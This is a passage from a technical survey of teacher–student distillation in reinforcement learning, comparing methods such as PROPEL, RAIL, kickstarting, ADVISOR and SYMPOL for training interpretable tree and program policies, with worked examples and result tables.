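| PROPEL, program, neural start | 98 (3) | 108 (2) | 140 (12) | – (17) | – (23) |
| PROPEL, tree, neural start | 78 (4) | 85 (1) | – (14) | – (17) | – (23) |

The students of fixed teachers crashed exactly as often as their teachers on every track. Each student probably inherited its own teacher's failures, since a network that cannot finish a lap provides no example of how to do so. PROPEL crashed less often on all five tracks when it started from the hand-written controller. Its programs were faster than those from program search, and its trees were faster than VIPER's.

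However, this comparison changes both the teacher and the starting point, because the students of fixed teachers did not start from the hand-written controller, which was slow but never crashed. The rows with a neural start show PROPEL's results without that controller. Its programs were still 10–15% faster than those from program search on the first three tracks, and they crashed less on the first two. On Aalborg they crashed slightly more often, and on the two hardest tracks they failed as often as the network. PROPEL's reliability on the hard tracks therefore came mostly from its starting point. A possible explanation is that PROPEL improves a program through small corrections, which may not be enough to fix one that cannot complete a lap.

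Two simpler tasks are better evidence for adapting the teacher, because the hand-written controllers were almost useless on them. On mountain car, the controller scored 0.6 and DDPG 97.2. PROPEL's programs scored 95.6 and its trees 96.6, compared with 67.0 for program search and 64.9 for VIPER. On a pendulum task, PROPEL's trees scored −139, close to DDPG's −133, while VIPER scored −394. Weak baselines may explain part of PROPEL's margin, since the trees in the 2026 pruning study nearly matched their fixed teachers on mountain car.

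PROPEL's programs also drove better on unfamiliar tracks. In tests on 20 pairs of different training and test tracks, the programs completed a lap in most runs for 10 pairs, PROPEL's trees for five and the networks for two. Rajabpour and colleagues found that slower neural drivers also transfer well. They suspect that PROPEL's programs would lose this advantage if the search made them as fast as the networks.

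### Penalties for being hard to copy

PROPEL keeps the teacher near the student by the way it constructs the teacher. Another approach subtracts a penalty from the teacher's reward whenever the two disagree. At the fork, suppose the student currently takes the narrow road and repeats L, and each disagreement costs the teacher c. The teacher's best options are then worth

- narrow road: 10 − 2c, because the student is wrong at two bends;
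- safe road: 8 − c, because the student disagrees only at the fork.

The teacher changes roads if the penalty c is greater than 2. The student can then copy it perfectly and earn 8. With a smaller penalty, the teacher stays on the narrow road and the student still earns nothing.

Inala and colleagues used such a penalty in 2020 to train readable students, and Rajabpour and colleagues describe and retest their method. The student is a *state machine*, a set of modes with one action each and simple tests for switching between them. To leave a tight parking space, for example, one mode drives forward and to the left until the car in front is within 0.30 units, and the next reverses to the right. The teacher is a search for action sequences that have a high return and stay close to what the student would do. The penalty steers the search away from manoeuvres that a few modes cannot express. The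 student then groups the teacher's actions into modes and searches for suitable tests, and the cycle repeats.

In the retest, Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 of these machines, and only two got out of the space from all 100 test positions. On average, the machines succeeded in 26% of attempts at the training difficulty and 16% in tighter spaces. The 15 DQNs averaged 86% and 18%, and none succeeded from every test position. The machines' success rate fell less than the DQNs' when the task became harder, but it was much lower to begin with. The retest had no version without the penalty, so it does not show whether adapting the teacher helped.

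Most later work on penalised teachers has students that are large neural networks with poorer sensors than the teacher. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train the teacher to maximise the sum over an episode of

r(s, a) − D(teacher, student)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two policies' action probabilities differ, which is zero when they are equal. The gradient of this objective has two parts. One leads the teacher away from states where the student would act differently, and the other changes the teacher's action within a state to be more like the student's. Producing a camera image at every step would be slow, so a third network predicts the student's actions from the teacher's inputs.

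In a small demonstration, a shortcut to the goal runs through a maze with lava on either side of the path. The teacher can tell path from lava, but the student cannot. An ordinary teacher takes the shortcut, and its students fail. The penalised teacher goes around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test run.

A harder test had a drone fly past pillars using a camera. The teachers knew where the pillars were, and all of them succeeded in more than 98% of flights. Students succeeded in 5% of flights with behaviour cloning, 8% with DAgger and 46% with the penalised teacher, which had learned to point the camera in the direction of flight. The same system without the penalty still reached 38%, so most of the improvement came from something else, probably the final network layers that the student and teacher shared. The eight-point difference is small relative to the variation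 between the three training runs. On a second task, opening a drawer with a robot arm, the penalised teacher learned to keep its arm from hiding the handle. The student's success rate also rose, but the paper gives different figures in its text and its table.

A teacher can also become too similar to its student. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes runs in which a teacher with extra information became almost identical to the student early in training and then did poorly. Training the two together, with equal weight on each objective, reduced the failures that occurred when the researchers trained only one.

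### RAIL: limiting what the teacher can use

RAIL, Mammadov and colleagues' method, restricts the teacher's information and leaves the reward unchanged. It aims to satisfy their condition for a zero imitation gap by basing the teacher's actions only on what the student can also work out. One network, the teacher's encoder, turns the teacher's observation into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and a second encoder does the same for the student's observation. A single policy chooses actions based on the embedding, which comes from the teacher's encoder during training and from the student's encoder afterwards.

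Three losses train the encoders on pairs of observations from the same moment:

- The *contrastive loss* makes the two embeddings of one moment more similar to each other than to embeddings of other moments. If tᵢ and sᵢ are the teacher's and student's embeddings of moment i, the loss is −log[exp(tᵢ·sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(tᵢ·sⱼ/τ)], averaged with the same formula in the other direction. The number τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities.
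- The *alignment loss* makes the two embeddings of one moment as nearly equal as possible.
- The *stability loss* penalises changes to the encoders that would alter the policy's current outputs.

The contrastive loss removes the teacher's private information. If the teacher's embedding contained information the student lacks, it would vary where the student's embedding stayed the same, and the pairs would match less well. But this loss can be near zero before the match is exact. For example, with two moments and τ = 0.05, the loss is about 0.02 when matching embeddings have a similarity of 0.9 and the others 0.7. The alignment loss keeps pushing the 0.9 toward 1, which matters because small differences in the embedding can change the policy's action.

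Reinforcement learning normally adjusts every network that contributes to an action. RAIL blocks this adjustment at the encoders because training would otherwise put private information back into the embedding to help the teacher earn more reward. Mammadov and colleagues tested this in a grid where the goal is in one of four corners and only the teacher is given its location. With blocking, the student always found the goal within the time limit. Without it, the student succeeded only 28% of the time, although the teacher still always succeeded. A separate network used to predict the goal's location from RAIL's embeddings was right 25.4% of the time, about as often as guessing would be.

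The other tasks were a grid with obstacles where the student sees only the three cells ahead of it, a room where the student has to find five boxes with a camera, and half-cheetah with half of the image hidden. The table gives the students' success rates for the first three tasks and their returns for the last:

| Training method | Corners | Obstacles | Boxes | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
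| Behaviour cloning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −268 |
| DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| Penalised teacher | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 721 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |
| Reward only, no teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |

When Mammadov and colleagues removed the difference in information between teacher and student, the students trained by behaviour cloning, by DAgger and by the penalised teacher all matched or came close to their teachers. The missing information therefore explains most of the failures. The penalty also lowered the teacher's own score on half-cheetah, where the penalised teacher earned 963, compared with 2,187 for an ordinary teacher and 2,628 for RAIL's.

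In the two grid tasks, a student that learned from reward alone did as well as RAIL's. RAIL's advantage appeared only with camera images, where it helps to learn what an image means separately from how to act. The tasks also favoured RAIL, since each gave the teacher information that the student lacked.

RAIL would not make a student readable, because its embeddings contain 64 to 256 numbers with no stated meaning, and a decision tree that tested them would explain very little. If the tree has meaningful inputs, the principle is easier to apply by training the teacher on those inputs. This closes the information gap without encoders, but it does not help if the tree is too small to express the teacher's policy. PROPEL and the penalty on disagreement address that problem because both compare the teacher with the student's actual actions.

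### When distillation beats direct learning

In Song and colleagues' experiments, motor noise weakened distillation relative to direct reinforcement learning. The teachers knew the exact state of the simulated body, and the students were neural networks that usually saw the last three camera images. Without motor noise, DAgger students did best with the walker, the dog and the humanoid. They also took less time than students that learned from reward, even counting the teacher's training. Behaviour cloning kept up only on the easier walker. With motor noise, giving the students more images sometimes helped direct reinforcement learning but not distillation.

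A simplified model explains why randomness matters. Suppose each observation identifies the state with probability 1 − δ and may be misleading otherwise. If movement is predictable, earlier observations help to identify the current state, and the student becomes more certain over time. In that case, Song and colleagues prove that a DAgger-like method loses at most

O(δ) + 2H√S (8δ)^(L/2)

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, L the number of recent observations the student uses, and the return lies between 0 and 1. With H = S = 100 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 0.08 for eight observations. With four it exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information.

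If each movement is highly random, the past gives little information about the present. Song and colleagues construct tasks in which the student's behaviour must differ from the teacher's by an amount proportional to δH, up to a limit, however many observations it uses. A student that learns from reward can look for the best action given its own uncertainty, without having to reproduce the teacher's choices.

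These results may not carry over directly to trees and programs. The comparison depends on how well direct learning works, and a neural student can be trained by following a gradient of the reward, which most readable policies lack. Also, when a tree's inputs are exact measurements, they are enough to identify the state, so noisy motors need not make its teacher harder to copy.

### Teachers that train with extra noise

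Song and colleagues also found that the best teacher to copy may be one that trained under harder conditions than the student will face. They trained teachers with different amounts of random motor noise, then trained DAgger students of each teacher at a noise level of 0.2. Some teachers that had trained with more noise than this produced better students than the teacher that had trained at 0.2, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog.

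The student only needs to know what action the teacher would take, so confusing two states is harmless if the teacher does the same thing in both. Adding noise to the teacher's actions can encourage this by making the teacher leave a margin for error. Suppose any steering angle from −1 to 1 is safe in one state, and any angle from −0.8 to 1.2 is safe in a similar one. Without noise, the teacher could choose −1 in the first and 1.2 in the second. If noise can shift its action by up to 0.9, the only choices that are always safe are −0.1 to 0.1 in the first state and 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. The two actions now differ by at most 0.4, so confusing the states matters much less.

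When the noise exceeds 1, no action in this example is completely safe, and the teacher's choices may diverge again. Song and colleagues present a similar model as one possible mechanism and do not claim that noise helps in general. When the student's motors had no noise, the best teacher had trained without noise.

Al-Tamari and Kadour added noise to a finished teacher's actions, which changed only the states in their recording. Adding noise while the teacher trains changes the policy itself. This could also make the policy easier for a tree to copy, since a tree loses less when the teacher's action varies little within each leaf. Song and colleagues tested only neural students, but trying this with a tree would require only a noisier simulator during the teacher's training.

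## Reducing the teacher's influence as the student improves

Imitation helps a student most at the start of training. When rewards are rare, an untrained student may play thousands of episodes without receiving any, so it can't learn from reward how to improve, but a teacher can still give it a target action in every state. Once the student receives reward regularly, it can learn from its own results which actions work well, and some of these differ from the teacher's. If training still penalises disagreement at that point, the penalty discourages those actions and limits the student's improvement.

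Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RetireOPD*, derive a condition for when this happens. Their students are language models, but the argument applies to any student that learns by gradient. Let g be the direction that raises the student's return fastest, h the direction that increases its disagreement with the teacher fastest, and λ the teacher weight. A small training step of size η moves the student by η(g − λh), which changes its return by about

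η(‖g‖² − λ g·h)

Suppose g and h both have length 1 and λ is 0.5. If g·h = −1, return and agreement rise together, and the step increases return by 1.5η. If g·h = +1, a higher return requires more disagreement, and the step increases return by only 0.5η, compared with η when training on reward alone.

The same step changes the disagreement by about η(g·h − λ‖h‖²). If the disagreement stops falling, either g·h is positive, so the two aims conflict, or h is close to zero and the teacher has little left to add. This warning sign is measurable during training, although random variation between episodes makes it harder to detect. When Yu and colleagues trained a model on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, its disagreement with the teacher shrank and then grew.

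### The kickstarting objective

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put both aims into one loss and let the balance between them change during training:

loss = reward loss + λₖ × H(teacher, student)

H(teacher, student) = −Σ teacher(a|s) log student(a|s)

The sum runs over all actions a. H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's action probabilities equal the teacher's. λₖ is the teacher weight at training step k. As in DAgger, the student chooses the actions, so the loss covers the states that the student visits.

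The fork in the road example shows the effect of λ. The teacher always takes the narrow road, but a student that can only repeat one move earns 0 on the narrow road and 8 on the safe road. If the student takes the narrow road with probability q, its expected return is 8(1 − q) and the teacher term at the fork is −λ log q. At q = 0.5, the cross-entropy −log q is 0.69, so the teacher term is 2.8 with λ = 4 and 0.28 with λ = 0.4.

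If the reward loss is the negative of the return and we ignore the bends, the total loss is lowest when the student takes the narrow road with probability q = λ/8. With λ = 4, the student takes that road half the time and gets an average return of 4, however long it trains. With λ = 0.4, it takes the road 5% of the time and averages 7.6. It averages the full 8 only when λ reaches zero.

### How fast to lower the weight

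Schmitt and colleagues tested different schedules on 30 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, including mazes, foraging and laser tag. A score of 100 means human level on every task. The teacher was a small network with two image-processing layers, and the student had 15. Each score below is the average for the three best agents in a group that trained together. The second column shows the student's total exposure to the teacher, which is the weight times the number of frames in billions.

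| Teacher weight | Total exposure | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher itself | – | 21.6 | 39.7 |
| Student without a teacher | 0 | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 0.5 | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 1 | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 1 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 2 | 40.0 | 51.5 |
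| 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 4 | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Constant 1 | 10 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant 2 | 20 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| Automatic tuning | varies | 39.4 | 56.9 |

After 1 billion frames, every student with a teacher was about 10 points ahead of the student without one. The schedule made little difference at that point but a large difference later. Students with a constant weight stayed close to the teacher's score and finished about 10 points below the student that never had a teacher. The other students' final scores closely followed total exposure. Two schedules with an exposure of 1 ended at 60.8 and 60.5, and two with an exposure of 2 ended at 53.1 and 51.5. The student on the slowest schedule finished slightly below the one without a teacher, even though it trained on reward alone for 6 billion frames after the schedule ended.

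A schedule can also reduce the student's exposure to the teacher in other ways. *GIFT* (2026), a method for language models, keeps the weight on the teacher's loss at 1 but applies that loss to fewer and fewer positions in the text. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that DeepMind's Adaptive Agent trained with a teacher for its first four billion updates and then continued without one.

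In the kickstarting experiment, the student was a larger network than its teacher, so it had spare capacity and the teacher's ability was its main limit. A tree or program is far simpler than its teacher and may never come close to the teacher's return. Removing the teacher can still help such a student, as in the fork example, but the schedules that worked for the larger network provide little evidence about how fast to do it.

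### Tying the weight to performance

Automatic tuning removes the need to choose a schedule in advance. Schmitt and colleagues trained a population of agents side by side. At intervals, they compared each agent with another chosen at random and, if the other was clearly better, replaced the first agent's network and settings with copies of the other's. They also made small random changes to the settings, including the teacher weight. In the best agent, the weight was close to zero after 2 billion frames. The final score of 56.9 was lower than the scores from the best manual schedules but higher than those from poorly chosen ones.

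The same method can set a separate weight for each of several teachers. In a laser-tag task with one opponent, rewards were so rare that the specialist teacher had learned nothing, and that teacher's weight soon fell to zero. The student mastered the task anyway, using what it had learned from the teacher for a similar task with three opponents. Across all 30 tasks, however, separate weights were hardly better than one shared weight.

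A more direct rule compares the student's score with the teacher's. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) tested this in QDagger, which combines DAgger with learning Q-values from reward. A simple version sets the teacher's weight to λ = 1 − (student's score / teacher's score), with a minimum of zero, so a student at 60% of the teacher's score has a weight of 0.4. The paper found that a rule based on the ratio and a linear schedule both worked well, so the main benefit of measuring performance may be avoiding a search for the right schedule.

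Agarwal and colleagues also found that removing a teacher can make the student worse. On ten Atari games, students that learned Q-values by kickstarting scored lower as the teacher's influence ended, and the scores of a method that learned from demonstrations collapsed. The researchers suspect that imitation had distorted the Q-values, which then no longer agreed with the rewards. QDagger first trains the student on the teacher's recorded games, using both losses, and then lowers the weight while the student plays. It was the only method tested that outscored the teacher within 10 million frames, a fortieth of the teacher's training. In a separate test, a version with a constant weight improved on its teacher but soon levelled off.

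Yu and colleagues remove the teacher all at once when its disagreement with the student has stopped falling and the student succeeds at least 90% as often as the teacher. The student and teacher are language models of the same size, but the teacher also receives written tips for the task. On ALFWorld, the teacher succeeded in 79.7% of tasks. A mid-sized student succeeded in 75.0% when it learned from reward alone, 82.8% with a constant teacher weight, and 93.8% when the teacher was removed at step 60.

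Variants that removed the teacher between step 50 and step 100 scored between 89.0% and 91.4%. These results are good evidence for removing the teacher but weak evidence for the exact rule. One variant dropped the 90% condition and removed the teacher later, at step 100. Within a single run, dropping a condition can only make removal happen earlier, so the runs must have differed in other ways. Part of the gap between 89% and 94% is therefore probably chance.

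Rules that depend on the teacher's score work poorly for small students. The distilled half-cheetah tree, for example, reached only 56% of its teacher's score. If that is the best such a tree can do, the ratio rule never lowers the weight below 0.44, and the 90% rule never removes the teacher.

### ADVISOR: a weight for each state

A teacher can be useful in one state and misleading in another. ADVISOR, the method Weihs and colleagues developed for teachers that know more than their students, therefore sets the weight separately for each state:

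loss = w(s) × imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) × reward loss

w(s) = exp(−α d(s))

ADVISOR trains an *auxiliary policy* alongside the student to find d(s). The auxiliary policy receives the student's observations and learns only by imitation. The distance d(s) measures how far its action probabilities are from the teacher's, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as d(s) grows. The student's own disagreement with the teacher would be a worse measure, because an untrained student disagrees almost everywhere and would never start to imitate. The auxiliary policy always trains on the full imitation loss, so any large disagreement it still has after training marks a state where the student lacks the information to copy the teacher.

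In the lighthouse example, the auxiliary policy gives each direction a probability of ½ until it can see an end of the line. The distance is then log 2, or 0.69. With α = 4, the weight is 1/16, so the student learns almost entirely from reward. When an end is visible, the auxiliary policy might give the teacher's action a probability of 0.99, which makes the weight 0.96.

ADVISOR's advantage depended on the task. In a basic grid world where the agent crosses rivers of lava, ADVISOR scored 0.96, compared with 0.94 for existing combinations of imitation and reward. In one harder variant, it scored 0.8 and every other kind of method scored 0. It also did better when the teacher gave random actions near the goal, scoring 0.94 against 0.74. But when agents had to find objects in simulated homes, they succeeded slightly more often with training on reward alone (31.6% of attempts) than with ADVISOR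 (29.9%).

The weight does not fall as the student improves. It stays close to 1 wherever the auxiliary policy can copy the teacher, even if the teacher's action is poor. At the fork, the teacher always takes the narrow road, so the auxiliary policy copies that choice perfectly and the weight is 1. Reward therefore has no effect in the one state where the student needs it. The weight is low only at the bends, where it is too late to choose the other road.

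*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026), a paper on language models, proposes weighting each teacher action by its advantage for the *student*, which would handle this case. This advantage is the student's expected return if it takes that action and then continues by itself, minus its expected return from the current state. If the student chooses each road half the time, its expected return is 4 at the fork and 0 after taking the narrow road. The teacher's action therefore has an advantage of −4, and training makes the student less likely to take it. VIPER would favour the action because its Q-values are calculated as if the teacher drives the rest of the way. However, estimating the student's own values for actions it rarely takes can require many extra episodes.

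*REPAINT* (Tao, Genc and colleagues, 2021) uses advantages in a similar way when the teacher has learned a different task. It combines kickstarting with samples of the teacher's behaviour, scores the samples by the new task's rewards, and discards those whose advantage is below a threshold. Kickstarting alone usually helps little when the two tasks are very different.

### Imitation first, reward afterwards

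The simplest alternative is for the student to imitate the teacher until it is competent and then train on reward alone, so there is no weight to adjust. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Imitation for Vision-Based Agile Flight* (Xing, Romero and colleagues, 2024) used this approach for drone racing. The teacher knew the drone's exact position and speed, while the student had only camera images or the positions of the gates' corners in those images. The student first learned from the teacher with DAgger and then trained with PPO.

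The change to reward training is risky because PPO relies on a critic, and a new critic's estimates of future reward are initially wrong. Large updates based on them can erase what the student has learned. When Xing and colleagues simply continued with ordinary PPO, the student improved at first and then deteriorated. They made two changes:

- They froze the student while the critic trained, and gave the critic the drone's exact state to make its estimates more accurate.
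- They tied the size of the updates to the ratio of the student's current reward to its reward at the start of this phase. The student's updates grow only when it does better than it did at the start.

With image inputs and 10 million samples each, students trained only with DAgger completed 57–64% of trials on the three tracks, and those trained with DAgger and then on reward completed 76–85%. Students trained on reward alone never completed a trial with the same number of samples. On one track, Xing and colleagues varied the split and got the best result with 60% of the samples for imitation and 40% for reward. In tests with a real drone, the reward phase also shortened laps, for example from 8.06 to 7.67 seconds on the hardest track.

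Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Beats Joint*, compare this two-phase approach directly with mixed training. Their evidence is especially relevant because the student was smaller than its teacher, with 1.7 billion parameters against 8 billion. Both were language models, and each method had the same number of training steps. These are the percentages of problems solved at the first attempt:

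| Method | Logic puzzles | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| Reward only | 49.4 | 28.4 |
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 31.0 |
| Both, constant weight | 62.8 | 29.0 |
| Both, falling weight | 68.9 | 30.0 |
| Imitation, then reward | 80.6 | 31.8 |

A smaller student can therefore outperform its teacher, but it did so only on the puzzles, which were rare in the teacher's training. In mathematics, where the teacher was well trained, the student stayed far behind with every method, and the two-phase approach's lead over the best mixed methods was small enough to be due to chance.

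Li and colleagues explain the puzzle result by saying that imitation increases the number of puzzles the student can solve at least once in many attempts, and that training on reward then makes the correct solutions more likely. This explanation may not apply to a tree that always takes the same action in a given state, because such a tree doesn't produce a range of attempts to choose from.

Their rule of switching when the student's score stops rising under imitation is more widely useful. On two kinds of puzzle, imitation was still improving the student at step 100, and switching then gave better final results than switching at step 20 or 60. On a third, imitation stopped helping by step 20, and switching later made no difference. The rule does not depend on the teacher's score, so it also works for a tree that levels off at 56%.

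Imitating the teacher first and then training on reward is not always enough. In the four-door task, imitation teaches the student to open random doors, and it must then unlearn this and find a 10-symbol code by chance. Weihs and colleagues point out that this leaves the student worse off than one that never imitated. A more gradual transition can also prevent a sudden loss of return. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) periodically replaces a network with a fresh copy that learns from it. The method steadily lowers the teacher weight to zero and includes the reward loss from the beginning, because a student that has only imitated may do worse than its teacher when it takes over.

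### Trees that can learn by gradient

All these students were neural networks. Kickstarting needs a student whose action probabilities change smoothly with its parameters. An ordinary decision tree's probabilities don't, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes no actions and occasionally changes one completely.

A *differentiable* or *soft* decision tree replaces each yes-or-no test with a probability. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the formula

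p(x) = σ(β(w·x + b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of inputs, w and b are adjustable numbers, and β sets how sharp the test is. If w·x + b = 0.1, the state goes down the first branch with probability 0.52 when β = 1, 0.73 when β = 10 and almost 1 when β = 100. The tree's action probabilities are an average over all its leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. The reward loss and the teacher term then both have gradients with respect to every number in the tree, so the kickstarting loss can be used unchanged.

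Researchers have tested the two parts of this method separately. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained soft trees by following the gradient of the reward. The trees did at least as well as a neural network on every task tested. In the best case, ordinary trees obtained this way earned seven times the average reward of a tree trained on a fixed batch of data.

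*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) addresses the imitation half by distilling a teacher into soft trees with 3 to 31 tests. Training all the tests together was unstable, because a change near the top alters which states reach the tests below. Growing the tree step by step removed the instability and, when the tree had enough tests, brought its reward closer to the teacher's for the same number of tests. A similar instability could undo an imitated tree when reward training begins, so small initial updates like those of Xing and colleagues would be a sensible precaution. Turning the soft tree into an ordinary one afterwards may also reduce its return.

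There appears to be no published experiment that gradually reduces a teacher's influence while a decision tree trains on reward, though one may exist. It is even less certain that there are none for rule lists and programs. The closest work on readable students either ends the imitation abruptly or keeps changing the teacher. Garrido-Merchán's Prolog rules and the game-playing programs of Medeiros and colleagues start from imitation and then improve through a search that uses only reward, while PROPEL builds a new teacher from the student in every round. These examples show that readable students can benefit from reward after imitation, but they don't show whether a gradual transition would be better than a sudden one.

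### Students without a gradient

A tree with ordinary tests can still be trained indirectly with gradients. DTPO, a method by Vos and Verwer, computes gradients for the tree's outputs but not for its tests. It calculates how each action's score should change in the visited states to raise the return, then fits a tree to the adjusted scores using a standard learner for regression trees, which predict numbers.

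DTPO has no teacher, but adding one would be straightforward. When a softmax turns action scores into probabilities, the kickstarting term changes each score by λ × (teacher's probability − student's probability). Suppose the student at the fork takes each road half the time. Reward changes the narrow road's score by 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −2, and the teacher changes it by +0.5λ. With λ = 4 the two cancel, which matches the earlier result that this student stays at q = 0.5. With λ = 0.4 the net change is −1.8, and the student moves toward the safe road. The regression tree would fit targets that combine both changes, and λ could fall from one round to the next.

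For a program or a rule list, a search can score whole candidates instead:

score = return − λ × (number of disagreements with the teacher)

Over the five states in the teacher's recording, the narrow-road student disagrees with the teacher twice and earns 0, for a score of −2λ. The safe-road student disagrees three times and earns 8, for a score of 8 − 3λ. At λ = 10, the search ranks the narrow-road student higher, with −20 against −22. When λ falls below 8, it ranks the safe-road student higher. No gradient leads from one student to the other, so the search must keep or regenerate the safe-road candidate until λ is low enough. An evolutionary search does this by maintaining a varied population. *SMOSE* (2024) describes earlier work that combines evolution with Q-learning, in which evolution shapes the tree and the tree also learns from reward as it acts.

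Other methods change an existing tree and use return to decide whether the change is worthwhile. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts with a tree distilled from a teacher, removes parts of it, and measures the reward of the smaller trees. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) instead grows a tree, but only when the estimated return of the whole policy would rise by enough to justify the extra size.

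These methods make up for the missing gradient by running additional episodes. The pruning study reports a return of 233 ± 58 for its lunar lander tree. If 58 is the standard deviation between episodes, an average over 100 episodes is still uncertain by about 6 points, and the difference between two similar trees by about 8. Reducing the uncertainty in the difference to 2.5 points would take more than 1,000 episodes per tree. Comparing a candidate's actions with the teacher's on recorded states requires no new episodes, so the teacher can help decide which candidates to test first even if it has no weight in the final choice. However, this comparison would rank the wrong student first at the fork.

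## Training the interpretable policy without a teacher

A student that learns from reward alone needs no teacher to train, query or remove. The case for using one anyway rests on four premises:

1. Reward trains a neural network more easily than it trains a tree or program.
2. The student's policy class contains a good policy.
3. Fitting a tree to labels is easier than learning one from reward.
4. The copy loses little return.

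Training with or without a teacher requires the interpretable class to contain a good policy, so that premise is not a reason to prefer either approach. It holds for many small tasks. Vos and Verwer trained trees of several sizes and got near-optimal returns with 8 leaves on the 4×4 frozen lake and 16 leaves on a pendulum task. Cart-pole with the pole hanging down at the start needed 64 to 128 leaves. The other three premises are about differences between the two approaches, and the evidence on them is mixed.

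### Learning a tree from reward

Soft trees can learn from reward by gradient, but to get a readable tree at the end, someone has to *harden* the soft one, keeping a single input in each test and a single branch for each state. This can ruin the policy. In experiments by Marton and colleagues, a soft tree scored the full 500 on cart-pole and its hardened version 128. The root test of one such tree was

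σ(−1.14 × position − 0.30 × velocity + 0.94 × angle + 0.11 × angular velocity + 0.99)

If hardening keeps only the input with the largest weight, this test depends on the cart's position and ignores the pole's angle, even though the angle's weight is almost as large.

SYMPOL, the method Marton and colleagues propose, trains an ordinary tree with single-input tests from the start, so the tree doesn't need to be hardened. It stores the tree in a *dense* form, where each test has a score and a threshold for every input but uses only the input with the highest score. Cart-pole has four inputs, so each test has four scores and four thresholds, and only one threshold is active. Training can switch a test to another input by raising that input's score, without rebuilding the tree.

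For an active input x with threshold τ, the result of the test is

round(σ(x − τ))

which is 1 if x is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. Rounding leaves no useful gradient. SYMPOL gets around this with the *straight-through* trick: the tree acts on the rounded result, but training calculates the gradient as if the rounding were absent. Suppose x = −0.2 and τ = 0.1. Then σ(−0.3) is 0.43, which rounds to 0. The true gradient is zero, but the unrounded function has a slope of about 0.24, so training can lower τ if a result of 1 would be better. Once τ falls below −0.2, the result changes to 1 and the state takes the other branch. The same trick lets training adjust the scores that select the input.

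The drawback is that the gradient is computed for a slightly different function from the tree that chooses the actions. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) argue in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* that the resulting errors may accumulate over the many updates of reinforcement learning. Their method, DTSemNet, builds a neural network whose output is identical to that of a hard tree, so it can be trained with ordinary gradients when the actions form a finite list. They report that it performs as well as neural networks on such tasks with up to 10 actions and 32 inputs. However, DTSemNet's tests are oblique, and a test that weighs 32 inputs is much harder to read than one of SYMPOL's.

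To limit the instability caused by changing tests near the root, SYMPOL collects more experience between updates as training proceeds and increases the number of examples per update at the same rate. By the end, it collects 128 times as much experience between updates as at the start. It also uses weight decay to keep the input scores and leaf values small enough for training to change them later. The complete method's scaled score averages 0.99 over five control tasks. The average falls to 0.60 without the increase in experience, 0.37 without the increase in examples per update, and 0.87 without weight decay.

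These are the average returns on the five tasks:

| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Hardened soft tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −205 | −72 |
| Mountain car, continuous force | 94 | 96 | −10 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −1,343 | −191 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −150 | −221 | 241 |

On the first three tasks, SYMPOL's trees did about as well as the network after the same million steps. In the grid room with a wall of lava, they did better, scoring 0.953 against the network's 0.760. So on small problems, at least, a network is not always easier to train than a tree.

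Lunar lander is a clear exception, with SYMPOL scoring 298 points below the network. The distilled tree in the 2026 pruning study scored 233, so a tree can land the spacecraft. But that tree had a size limit of 1,024, while SYMPOL's trees averaged 55 nodes on this task, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from training and how much from size. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, still lists reinforcement learning among the fields where tree-based models struggle, and attributes this to both their structure and the way they learn.

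### What the copy loses

Marton and colleagues attribute the weak results of distilled and hardened trees to *information loss*, meaning the difference between the policy that training optimised and the tree that people read. They measure it with Cohen's d:

d = (trained policy's mean return − final tree's mean return) / standard deviation

By convention, a value above 0.8 is a large effect. The averages were 3.4 for distilled trees of depth 5, 2.5 for those of depth 8, 3.1 for hardened soft trees, and −0.02 for SYMPOL.

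SYMPOL's figure is close to zero by design, because the trained policy is the final tree and only chance differences between validation and test episodes remain. A low value therefore does not imply a good policy, as the lunar lander result shows. Dividing by the standard deviation can also reverse a comparison. On lunar lander, the depth-5 tree lost 453 points relative to its teacher and the depth-8 tree lost 406, but d is 4.8 for the depth-5 tree and 8.2 for the depth-8 tree. The drop in return is a better measure of how much performance is lost in copying.

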